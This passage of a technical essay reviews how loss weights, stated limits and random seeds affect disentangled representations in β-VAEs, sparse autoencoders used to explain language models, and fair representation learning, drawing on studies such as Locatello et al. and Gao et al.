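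Suppose the cloud for one picture has a variance of 0.01 in size and 0.25 in brightness, because a small error in size spoils the rebuilt picture more. After a 45-degree rotation, both variances are 0.13 and their covariance is 0.12. The encoder cannot produce this tilted cloud, so the rotated version has a worse loss. If both variances had been 0.1, the cloud would have been round and the rotation would not have changed the loss. Kumar and Poole (2020) prove more generally, in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, that when the variances all differ, the only rotations or reflections that leave the loss unchanged are those that reorder or flip the dimensions. Other kinds of mixing need a separate analysis.

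Kumar and Poole tested this on 4,000 artificial data points with two factors. They trained many models for different lengths of time and measured the angle between the true axes and the learned ones. With an encoder that could not tilt its clouds, the angles converged on a single solution as the loss improved. They do not claim that this makes disentanglement reliable. They acknowledge that Locatello and colleagues found very different results between random seeds, and suggest that training may stop before reaching the best solution, in which case their theorem does not apply.

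In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) separated the encoder's contribution from that of the loss. They trained a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with a loss weight called β, and then trained it again with the same loss formula but a more flexible encoder, which could tilt and bend the distribution it assigned to each input. They scored each model on how far each dimension predicted only one factor, where 1 is perfect. With the flexible encoder, the average score over ten seeds fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on pictures of simple three-dimensional scenes, and from 0.19 to 0.10 on flat shapes. The 0.53 average had a large standard deviation of 0.30, but four other measures also fell on both datasets. Much of the readability that people might credit to β therefore depended on the original encoder being unable to tilt or bend its distributions.

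Simon and colleagues also propose an explicit assumption to replace this accidental one. If f is the process that turns factors into a picture, they require that

(∂f/∂zᵢ) · (∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 whenever i ≠ j

In other words, a small change in one factor must alter the picture in a direction perpendicular to the change that any other factor makes. This is roughly true of the discs, since size alters pixels at the rim and brightness alters pixels inside it. Suppose the effect of size has length 3 and that of brightness has length 1. The product above is then (1² − 3²)/2 = −4 for the rotated dimensions, so the assumption excludes them. If both effects had length 1, the product would be zero and the assumption would allow the rotated dimensions.

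This exception explains why their first theorem requires that at most one factor be Gaussian. Under that condition, independent factors with perpendicular effects are identifiable. The discs have two Gaussian factors, so the theorem does not cover them. If the factors are evenly spread instead, neither kind of rotation preserves both independence and perpendicular effects. A plain rotation turns the square of possible values into a diamond, which makes the dimensions dependent. The bent rotation from Theorem 1 keeps the square, but the effects are no longer perpendicular.

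A second theorem does not require the factors to be independent, but it does require that each factor has a limited range and that every combination of values can occur. For example, altitude and temperature are correlated, but a heated room on a mountain is possible. Both theorems also require f to meet some technical smoothness conditions.

To test the theorems, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows (networks that transform data reversibly) on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Models trained in the standard way fitted the data well but consistently failed to recover the factors. Adding a penalty on effects that were not perpendicular brought many models close to perfect recovery, even when the factors were dependent. This shows that an extra loss term can produce readable dimensions. The penalty worked because it took different values for readable and mixed versions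 of the representation, and because the researchers had built the data to satisfy the assumption.

Simon and colleagues' theorems are consistent with Theorem 1, which concerns learning without such assumptions, although they present them as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) uses different assumptions that also concern how the factors produce the data, with only minimal ones about how the factors are distributed. It identifies groups of dimensions even when the process is not reversible. It is hard to check whether real data satisfy any of these assumptions without already knowing the factors. In loan applications, losing a job and getting divorced might both raise debts and missed payments, and then their effects would overlap instead of being perpendicular. Simon and colleagues also describe enforcing their condition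 efficiently on high-dimensional data as an open problem.

Extra information about the factors is often easier to justify. Locatello and colleagues recommend grouped examples, time order and interaction with the environment, and Sevetlidis adds labels to the list. Each would settle the case of the discs:

- **Labels.** If a person records that a disc has size 2, a dimension that gives 2.12 is wrong. (Networks trained on human-named concepts use this remedy.)
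- **Interventions and pairs.** If someone turns up the light and leaves the disc alone, the readable version changes in one number and the rotated version in two. A preference for fewer changes selects the readable one.
- **Time order.** Suppose that in a video each frame's size has a correlation of 0.9 with the next frame's, and brightness only 0.1. In the readable version, neither dimension helps to predict the other's next value. In the rotated version, each dimension has a correlation of −0.4 with the next value of the other, and a penalty on this correlation tells the versions apart.

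In all of these cases, the user's knowledge of the factors enters through the data or the choice of loss term, and a weight can only make that term count for more.

### Equally good models with contradictory explanations

Identifiability also matters to someone who reads only explanations of decisions and never inspects the representation. Let x₁ be the age of an applicant's oldest account and x₂ the average age of all their accounts, on comparable scales. Suppose the two were equal for every past applicant. One model computes its score as x₁ and another as 2x₂ − x₁. For an applicant with both values at 3, each model gives a score of 3. If we explain the score by multiplying each input by its coefficient, the oldest account contributes +3 in the first model and −3 in the second. We cannot tell from past data which is right, but the models would give different scores to a future applicant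 whose two values differed.

This happens with real models too. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Brunet, Anderson and Zemel in which models with nearly identical accuracy gave attributions of opposite sign to the same feature, and no diagnostic could predict when this would happen. It also cites evidence that advice on how to change a decision, such as paying off a certain debt, can be valid for one model and useless for an equally accurate one. An explanation can be perfectly faithful to its model and still depend on which of the equally good models training happened to produce.

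Readable models also have this problem, since both formulas in the example above are readable. Madsen and colleagues, who build language models at the company Guide Labs, respond by setting the terms of the explanation before training. Every run must express its output through the same list of concepts and use the same definition of a missing input. This makes explanations from two runs comparable, but the runs still end with different parameters, so the same concept may contribute different amounts in each.

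A single trained network can also have many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit (a part of the network that connects inputs to the output). They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and an average of about 536 consistent ways per circuit to read the neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR.

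They also tried the opposite approach, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for each inside the network. A match counted as perfect if replacing a group of neurons' activity always had the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even interventions did not single out one explanation.

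As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network in that comparison had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. They also acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, and that a user who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. This last point is a good defence of a debugging tool, but it is less helpful to a refused applicant, who wants to know why they were refused and may receive one of several explanations that fit equally well.

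*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to post-hoc methods in general. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain activity using a standard analysis. Interpretability methods can fail in the same way. By 2025, studies had obtained plausible results by applying feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches to networks with random parameters.

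The paper treats an explanation as a simple model fitted to observations of a larger one, and argues that for many common questions those observations do not determine the explanation. With probes, attributions and sparse autoencoders, this is mainly because many simple models fit the same observations. Methods that remove or replace parts of a network have a different problem. Several pathways may each be enough to produce the behaviour, so removing one can change nothing even though the network was using it. The paper recommends repeating every analysis on a randomized copy of the network, reporting uncertainty, and using more targeted interventions. It is a position paper and leaves open which questions have a unique answer.

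### Comparing explanations after a change of weight

Suppose the lender trains with λ = 1 and then with λ = 10, and runs an attribution tool on the same refused applicant each time. The top factor is a short credit history for the first model and high debt for the second. The lender can't conclude from this that raising the weight made the model rely less on credit history. The second run might have reached a different, equally good model even with λ still at 1, or the attribution tool might have returned another of several explanations that fit. Comparing the fourth latent dimension of the two models is even less informative, since nothing in the loss gives that dimension the same role in both.

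The lender can separate these possibilities by training several models at each weight with different random seeds, and repeating the attribution on each model with different settings. If credit history ranked first in nine of ten models at λ = 1 and two of ten at λ = 10, the weight would be the likely cause. If it ranked first in six at λ = 1 and five at λ = 10, the original difference was probably chance. Measuring how one change in the weight affects one explanation this way takes twenty training runs. The result is also an average effect, which may differ from the effect on the single model that refused the applicant.

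Approval rates, prediction error and the accuracy of a capable adversary need less care to compare, because they do not depend on how a model arranges its dimensions. Rotating the representation does not change them. They still vary between seeds, but the lender can measure them without choosing among explanations.

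## Experiments that turn the weight in autoencoders

The twenty training runs the lender would need are few by research standards. Researchers have trained thousands of autoencoders with different loss weights and random seeds and measured the resulting representations. Many of these experiments use artificial pictures, because researchers know the true factors behind them and can check whether any latent dimension follows one. More recent experiments use sparse autoencoders, which are trained to explain language models and often have a loss weight too.

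### The β-VAE loss

The Gaussian cloud from which a variational autoencoder draws a random point to rebuild a picture has a centre μ and a variance σ² in every latent dimension. Training a β-VAE minimizes

L = rebuilding error + β·D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the cloud is from a simple fixed distribution called the prior. The usual prior is a standard Gaussian in each dimension, and D is then a sum over the dimensions:

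D = Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

In an ordinary variational autoencoder, the loss weight β is 1. In 2017, Higgins and colleagues proposed making β adjustable and setting it above 1.

A dimension that gives every picture the same cloud, with centre 0 and variance 1, adds nothing to D and gives the decoder no information. An informative dimension always adds to D. For the discs that vary in size and brightness, if the brightness clouds have a variance of 0.25 and their centres vary between pictures with a variance of 0.75, brightness adds 0.69 to D on average. If losing brightness would raise the rebuilding error by 2, it is worth keeping at β = 1. At β = 4 the same clouds add 2.77 to the loss, so training will widen them or stop using the dimension.

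*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) shows that the average of D has two parts: the amount of information the representation carries about the picture, and the mismatch between the overall distribution of the random points and the prior. Raising β penalizes both. The prior's dimensions are independent, so researchers hoped that a closer match would make the learned dimensions independent too. They also had the intuition that a network with little capacity should recover the true factors because that would be the most efficient way to store a picture (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, 2020).

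Other methods change the penalized quantity. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE keep the ordinary divergence and add a weighted penalty on dependence between dimensions, so that the added penalty does not also fall on useful information. DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II penalize the mismatch between the overall distribution and one with independent dimensions. AnnealedVAE sets a target for D, raises it during training, and penalizes the distance from it. AnnealedVAE comes closest to a stated limit, but its target is only an amount of information and does not specify what each dimension should hold.

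### More than 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues trained these six methods on seven image datasets, with six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per strength. Repeating the experiments for all 12,600 combinations would take about two and a half years on one graphics processor. The images showed flat shapes, cars, toys and simple three-dimensional scenes. Three of the datasets were variations on the flat shapes, with random colours, noise, or patches of Munch's *The Scream* in the background. Every model had ten latent dimensions and the same architecture, so the researchers could separate the effect of the penalty from that of the network.

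The penalties did reduce the dependence they were designed to reduce. As the strength rose, the dimensions of the random points generally became less correlated. But people who use a variational autoencoder usually take the centre of each cloud as the representation, and the dimensions of the centres generally became more correlated. (The main comparison leaves out AnnealedVAE.)

A made-up example shows how both can happen. At a low strength, the centres in two dimensions have a variance of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.2, and the clouds add independent noise with a variance of 0.1. The random points then have a correlation of 0.18. At a high strength, the centres have a variance of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the noise has a variance of 0.9. The correlation of the random points falls to 0.08 because the noise hides the stronger dependence between the centres.

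The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalizes the covariances of the centres directly and kept the centres nearly uncorrelated. A weighted term can therefore control a property of the representation quite well if it measures that property on the numbers people will read. Someone who raised the strength of the other methods and checked only the penalized quantity would have drawn the wrong conclusion about those numbers.

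Uncorrelated dimensions may still mix the factors, so Locatello and colleagues also scored every model on six measures of disentanglement. They then measured how much of the variation in the scores they could predict from the training choices. The choice of method explained 37% on average, and method and strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. The strength therefore added 22 percentage points, about half as much as the seed. On the pictures of cars, a model with a good seed and a bad strength often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good strength.

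A developer who trains many models needs labels for the true factors to tell which model is best, but these methods are meant to work without labels. Locatello and colleagues tried several substitutes for labels. They found that no regularization strength worked best across methods and data sets. The quantities that a developer can compute without labels, such as the reconstruction error and the KL divergence, were not consistently related to the disentanglement scores.

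They also tried choosing the method and strength on labelled pictures and reusing them elsewhere. They compared a model trained with the chosen setting against one picked at random from the whole experiment, and counted how often the chosen setting did at least as well:

| Where the chosen setting was tested | Same measure of disentanglement | Different measure |
|---|---|---|
| Same data set, new seed | 80.7% | 62.6% |
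| Different data set | 59.3% | 54.9% |

Even in the most favourable case, where the developer had labels for the same pictures, the chosen setting did worse than a random model about 20% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

The study may understate what the methods can do, because the researchers fixed the six strengths in advance, partly from published recommendations, and other values might have done better. They also tested whether disentangled representations let a classifier learn from fewer examples, by comparing its accuracy after 100 examples with its accuracy after 10,000, and found no reliable benefit. They did not test interpretability, which they list among the benefits that future work should try to demonstrate. The 12,600 combinations are therefore strong evidence about how a weight affects disentanglement scores, but they do not show whether a person would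 understand a high-scoring model better than a low-scoring one.

### Replications and separate constraints

Later studies mostly confirmed that β gives unreliable results. *A Sober Look* extends the experiment to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets, and also finds that measures of disentanglement differ systematically in what they count as disentangled.

Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues repeated the original β-VAE experiment on two-dimensional shapes in *β-VAE Reproducibility* (2021). Higgins and colleagues had reported a disentanglement score of 99.2% at β = 4, with a spread of 0.1 points, after discarding the worst half of their training runs. Fil and colleagues got an average of 89.1%, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points. Principal component analysis, a standard linear method with no β, scored 89.0%. The β-VAE did better with a convolutional network, a type designed for images,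 and often came close to the original figure. The choice of network mattered a great deal, as it did when Simon and colleagues replaced the encoder.

The best value of β also depended on the images. On the most complex set, computer-generated images of a robot experiment, β = 0.1 scored highest and β = 1 came second, although the method is designed for β above 1. Fil and colleagues suggest that these images produce a larger reconstruction error relative to the divergence, so the same β gives a different balance between the two. This is again the problem of units, and it means that a developer who knows what β = 4 does on one set of images cannot assume it does the same on another.

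Fil and colleagues also inspected trained models by eye, changing one latent dimension at a time and watching what happened to the rebuilt shape. Models with almost perfect scores generally represented only two of the five factors well, and even those two were sometimes mixed. This may be partly because the score can reach 100% when one of the factors is not disentangled, which is a known flaw. The inspection was informal, but it gives a direct reason not to treat a disentanglement score as a measure of what people can see.

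*Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (Shi, 2026) describes β as the multiplier for a limit on the divergence. Developers usually set β by hand because the correct value is too hard to compute. A high β improves disentanglement but can leave some dimensions with no information, and a low β does the reverse. Shi therefore treats reconstruction accuracy, divergence and the entropy of each latent dimension as separate soft constraints, each with its own multiplier. Entropy measures how varied a dimension's values are and sets an upper bound on how much the dimension can reveal about the true factors.

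On the flat shapes, the new constraint raised one disentanglement score from 0.847 for the best competing β-VAE to 0.891. The best configuration also cut the reconstruction error by 38%, though other configurations did not do as well. A developer can now monitor the entropy of each dimension, which is more informative than a single β. But these constraints are soft, so the model can violate them and incur a penalty, which is again weighted by a multiplier.

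Higher entropy did not always make the dimensions easier to read. Shi found that the model tended to merge factors with few possible values, such as shape and scale, into one dimension. The merged dimension has higher entropy than either factor alone, so the constraint rewards merging them. Two dimensions with lower entropy would have been more useful to a person who wanted to read off the shape.

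In a second experiment, Shi removed low-entropy dimensions from a model of handwritten digits for as long as a classifier stayed above 90% accuracy, which reduced the number of dimensions from ten to two. Here the user specifies an outcome and can understand the 90% threshold without knowing anything about the loss. But the threshold is a requirement on the classifier, and two dimensions that together identify ten digits must each carry information about several of them.

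### Sparse autoencoders and the L1 penalty

A variational autoencoder usually has fewer latent dimensions than input dimensions, whereas a sparse autoencoder, such as the one Tiwari and colleagues used, has many more. Sparse autoencoders are meant to replace numbers that each mean several things with features that each mean one thing.

The approach depends on the hypothesis that a concept in a language model corresponds to a direction in the model's activity instead of a single number, so there can be far more concepts than numbers. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) give the example of the word "Canada", for which the activity might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A sparse autoencoder should recover these directions and measure how strongly each is present.

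The traditional loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|

where x is the language model's activity, x̂ is the rebuilt version, and zᵢ is the strength of feature i. The second term is the L1 penalty. The autoencoder is a post-hoc tool, so anyone who uses it to explain a language model relies on a loss weight that somebody chose for the explanation.

The penalty is meant to keep few features active, but it also has the unwanted effect of lowering the strength of every feature that remains. Suppose a single feature is present with a true strength of 3. Training then minimizes (3 − z)² + λz, where z is the strength in the autoencoder, and the minimum is at z = 3 − λ/2. The strength is therefore 2.5 when λ = 1 and 2 when λ = 2. A feature with a true strength of 0.4 disappears entirely at λ = 1, as intended. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes the lowered strengths as a systematic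 underestimate of how strongly features are present. If a feature's strength differs between two autoencoders, the difference may come from λ.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) checked for this shrinkage in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They kept the decoder and the set of active features fixed and searched for the feature strengths that best reconstructed the activity. In autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty, these strengths tended to be higher than those the autoencoders had produced.

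### A count in place of the weight

Gao and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, recommended dropping the penalty. Their design, TopK, keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, strengths of 3, 2, 0.4 and 0.1 become 3, 2, 0 and 0. The loss is then only the rebuilding error. When the researchers repeated their check, they found no tendency to understate the strengths. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of how language models reason, chose TopK for the same reason.

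The number k also sets an explicit limit, such as 64 active features, so developers can compare two designs at the same sparsity without tuning λ for each. TopK rebuilt the activity more accurately than the L1 design at the same sparsity, and Gao and colleagues used it to train an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activity.

In a TopK autoencoder, a feature that never ranks among the k largest receives no training signal and stays permanently inactive, or "dead". In some of Gao and colleagues' tests, up to 90% of features died. They reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder by changing the starting parameters and adding a loss term for dead features. TopK therefore removes the weight that controls sparsity, but a typical training recipe still includes a weight on this added term. Gao and colleagues also concede that using exactly k features for every token (a word or part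 of a word) is probably not ideal, since some tokens need more than others. A variant called BatchTopK fixes only the average number of features per token across a batch, so the number can vary between tokens.

A user still has to choose k, and the best value depends on the measure of quality. When Gao and colleagues raised k, features became harder to explain by simple patterns of words, but removing a feature affected fewer of the language model's predictions, which suggests a more specific role. The second trend reversed when k came close to the number of dimensions in the original activity.

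### The wrong number of features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that there is a correct number of active features, and that using too few or too many produces wrong features. Researchers had usually treated the number as a matter of preference, with fewer features giving a simpler description and more features giving a more accurate one.

A simple example shows why. Suppose two features, A and B, usually occur together, each with strength 1, and the autoencoder may use only one feature at a time. If it has learned A and B correctly, it must leave one out whenever both are present, for a squared error of 1. A single mixed feature pointing halfway between them would reconstruct that case perfectly and have an error of 0.5 when A occurs alone. If both are present 80% of the time and A alone 20%, the average error is 0.8 for the correct features and 0.1 for the mixture, so training will produce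 the mixture.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso confirmed this on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder limited to 11 active features recovered all 50. One limited to 5 learned only mixtures of features, yet its reconstruction error was lower (2.73) than that of an autoencoder built from the correct features with the same limit (4.88). A developer who compared these two by reconstruction error at equal sparsity, as most papers do, would have discarded the correct one. With a limit of 18, some learned features were mixtures, but many were still correct.

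A wrong limit can also have a lasting effect, even after someone corrects it. When the limit started at 2 and gradually rose to 11 during training, the autoencoder kept many wrong features. Starting at 20 and lowering the limit to 11 worked.

If two subjects rarely occur together, a feature for one may also contain a negative amount of the other. The paper's example is a feature for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that these mixtures explain some disappointing results in activation steering, because a user who amplifies a mixed feature pushes the model in several directions at once, including some that may not correspond to any concept.

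Nobody knows how many features should be active at once in an autoencoder trained on a real language model. In tests on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, features predicted human-labelled categories best when about 200 were active. Many publicly available autoencoders use fewer than 100. The researchers propose a check that needs no labels. It measures how much the learned directions overlap, since directions that mix several features tend to have some of those features in common. The check found the right number in artificial data. On one layer of Gemma, the overlap measure had a broad minimum, and the researchers recommend the check mainly for ruling out numbers that are clearly too low.

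One of their results favours the weight. JumpReLU, another sparse autoencoder, learns a separate threshold for each feature and controls sparsity with a loss weight. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained it on the artificial data with many different weights, the number of active features stayed close to the correct 11 over a wide range, rather than changing in proportion to the weight. Someone who picked a weight without knowing the correct number would probably have done better than someone who guessed a value of k, even though the weight does not indicate how many features will be active. On Gemma, JumpReLU also performed better than BatchTopK when the number of active features was high.

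### Different seeds, different features

Even with a well-chosen number of active features, a second training run may find different ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the features of the two runs as closely as possible and counted a matched pair as shared if its directions were similar in both the encoder and the decoder. The runs shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B with an autoencoder of 131,000 features.

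Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the share of features found in a single run. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one run still appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in another run responded to single characters inside longer words. Someone reading through one autoencoder's features could not tell that a sensible feature was missing.

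TopK has the more understandable setting, but Paulo and Belrose also found that its features varied more with the seed than those of autoencoders with an L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity. Features that repeat across seeds are not necessarily correct, however, and a later test on artificial data, described below, favoured TopK.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the activity of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, changing only the seed. On average, a feature from one run had a close match in about 75% of the others, though most features reappeared either in nearly all the other runs or in almost none. The average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's, but the models differ, the autoencoders were half the size of those for Pythia, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions.

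Gerasimov and colleagues removed features and measured how much this worsened the autoencoder's reconstruction of GPT-2's activity and GPT-2's prediction of the next token. Removing stable features did far more damage than removing unstable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for those being active less often. Descriptions of unstable features tended to concern spelling or punctuation, while descriptions of stable features more often concerned phrases and broader meanings.

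Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but the unstable features of different runs together covered much the same directions. This is the same ambiguity as with the rotated discs, in a larger space. A user can reduce the problem by pooling features from several runs and keeping those that recur. The autoencoders that Gerasimov and colleagues built this way reconstructed the activity about as well as ordinary ones. However, the user has to train several autoencoders first, and the features that recur may or may not be the ones the language model uses.

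### Scores for interpretability

An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, so researchers rarely ask people to read them and use an automated score instead. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a language model receives up to 15 passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description of it. A second copy of the model receives the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The score is the fraction of correct predictions, so guessing would give about 0.5.

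A high score means that a language model could use the description to sort passages. It doesn't measure whether a person understands the feature or could predict how a different λ or k would change it. A description can also score highly when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored highly in an earlier version of the scoring method.

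Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder must learn meaningful features to score well. They began with artificial data made from 3,200 known features compressed into 100 numbers, with 20 active on average, and gave four designs the correct sparsity. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, although it accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the data. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real language, all four designs accounted for 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three between 7% and 9%.

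The researchers attribute TopK's advantage to its hard limit on every example, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. This is a reason to prefer a stated limit to softer controls. The results also qualify those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, whose 50 features were represented with 100 numbers and never overlapped, because the right count may not be enough when features are crowded together.

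Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues built autoencoders that could not learn properly and compared them with normal ones. In the mildest version, each feature's direction started at random and had to stay within about 37 degrees of that start. This is a tight restriction for Gemma-2-2B, whose activity at each token is a list of 2,304 numbers, because random directions in a space that large are nearly perpendicular. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for normal ones, on a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak.

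Stricter versions did worse. An autoencoder with completely fixed decoder directions accounted for 58% of the variation in the activity, compared with 85% for a normal one. With the encoder fixed instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. So learning does affect the scores, but not enough to distinguish a normal autoencoder from one whose features could barely move. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

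### Readable features and useful features

If people cannot judge thousands of features directly, they might still hope that autoencoders with higher interpretability scores are better tools for controlling a language model. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 90 sparse autoencoders, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features.

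They measured interpretability with an automated score like the one above. To measure steering, they amplified a feature while the language model answered an instruction. A judging model then gave the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. A feature for "cake" that made the model repeat the word endlessly would therefore score zero, even though the answer mentioned cake.

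The two scores were weakly positively correlated, with a Kendall's coefficient of 0.298. The coefficient is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, if we pick two of the 90 autoencoders at random, the one with the higher interpretability score also steers better about 65% of the time.

The relation depended on the number of active features. The coefficient was 0.54 with about 50 active, 0.18 at 160 and 320, and slightly negative at 520 and 820. With only 15 autoencoders at each level, the last four values could easily be due to chance. The interpretability score is therefore a more reliable guide for choosing an autoencoder for steering when few features are active than when many are. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest that features are also most likely to be mixtures at such low counts.

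Wang and colleagues then looked for the features that steer best. They amplified each feature and measured how much this changed the language model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Selecting the features with the largest changes improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. Among these features, the relation with interpretability disappeared, and the coefficient was about zero and sometimes negative. This analysis compares interpretability with the improvement from selection, which is narrower than how well each autoencoder steers. But it means that a developer cannot find the most effective features by choosing the autoencoder with the most readable ones.

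## Fair representations steered by a weight, a stated limit or a readable correction

The lender's task of hiding gender is known as fair representation learning. Some methods for it give the user a loss weight, some a stated limit, and some a readable correction to each entry in the original data. Because all three kinds of method address the same task, we can compare them more closely than experiments on disentanglement allow.

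### The task and its usual loss

Suppose a bank wants to share customer records with other companies without knowing how the records will be used. It re-encodes each record so that the companies can still make useful predictions but can't recover the customer's gender or age. Gender may be predictable from a combination of other columns, such as occupation and working hours, so deleting the gender column isn't enough. If the new representation contains no information about gender, decisions based only on it must favour men and women at the same rate, a property called demographic parity.

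The usual loss is the one that Knobbout criticises:

L = rebuilding error + α·A

Here A is the average natural logarithm of the probability that an adversary assigns to each person's actual gender. Training the adversary raises A, and training the encoder lowers L. If the adversary always assigns a probability of 1 to the actual gender, A is 0. If half the customers are women and the adversary can do no better than chance, A is −0.69. Hiding gender completely therefore lowers L by at most 0.69α. This is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.69 to the rebuilding error when α = 1, or less than 6.9 when α = 10.

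A developer doesn't know this addition before training, and Knobbout's experiments show that α doesn't guarantee a level of concealment either. In one experiment, the task was to hide whether a film review was positive, which would help someone sort reviews by topic and not by sentiment. Half of the 25,000 reviews were positive. A small neural network could recognise the positive ones with 81% accuracy from the original representations. After standard adversarial training with α = 1, a new network of the same kind averaged 69% over ten repetitions, give or take 12 points. The same weight therefore hid sentiment fairly well in some runs and barely at all in others.

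Knobbout also points out that several earlier studies chose the weight by trial and error or used an arbitrary constant, which would be awkward to defend to a refused applicant.

The best evidence in favour of weights is *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 45,079 experiments on methods that pursue fairness during training. For most of these methods, a larger weight generally gave fairer results, so a user can predict at least the direction of a change. The exception was adversarial debiasing, whose results showed no consistent pattern. The adversary in that method receives the model's predictions instead of its representation. Another method in the benchmark does apply an adversary to the representation, and its fairness was the most stable during training, so adversaries don't always make a weight unpredictable. But the bank still can't work out from the direction alone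 which weight would bring an adversary down to 60% accuracy.

### A limit on information about gender

Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, let the user set the limit directly. They measure what a representation reveals with mutual information, written I(z; u), where z is the representation and u is the protected attribute. It is the average of ln(p(u|z)/p(u)), which compares the probability of a person's actual gender after seeing the representation with the probability before. It is zero if the representation reveals nothing. Their problem is:

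maximize I(x; z | u) subject to I(z; u) < ε

The first quantity is the information the representation keeps about the original record x, beyond what gender alone provides. The user chooses ε.

Training can't easily compute these quantities, so it uses the rebuilding error for the first and two estimates, C₁ and C₂, for the second. Each estimate has its own limit and multiplier:

rebuilding error + λ₁(C₁ − ε₁) + λ₂(C₂ − ε₂)

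Song and colleagues show that four earlier methods, published between 2013 and 2018, approximately minimize this sum with fixed values of λ₁ and λ₂. With fixed multipliers, λ₁ε₁ and λ₂ε₂ are constants, so changing a limit changes every representation's loss by the same amount and doesn't affect which representation has the lowest loss. Song and colleagues instead use the Lagrangian method to adjust the multipliers during training.

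They tested this on three datasets, without telling the encoder what later users would predict:

- German credit records of 1,000 people, hiding whether each person was above a certain age.
- Records of more than 40,000 adults from the 1994 United States census, known as Adult, hiding gender.
- Health records of more than 60,000 patients, hiding age and gender together, which gives 18 groups.

The representations stayed within their limits. For comparison, the researchers trained models with fixed weights, using all 25 combinations of five values for each of the two weights. For each limit, a single run of their method kept more information about the original records than the fixed-weight models did, and it took about as long as one of the 25 runs. The method saves fewer runs for a user with several limits in mind, because the same 25 fixed-weight models can serve them all. For the four limits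 tested on each dataset, it needed four runs instead of 25.

In another experiment on Adult, they limited three kinds of unfairness at once, using demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity. Equalized odds compares men and women who have the same true outcome, and equal opportunity does so only for people with the favourable outcome. They set each limit to 0.1. For the fixed-weight version, they started every weight at 0.1 and doubled it until the model met the corresponding limit. They had to double all three weights four times, to 1.6, and the search used 12 times as much computation. The fixed-weight model also kept less information about the records and revealed more about gender.

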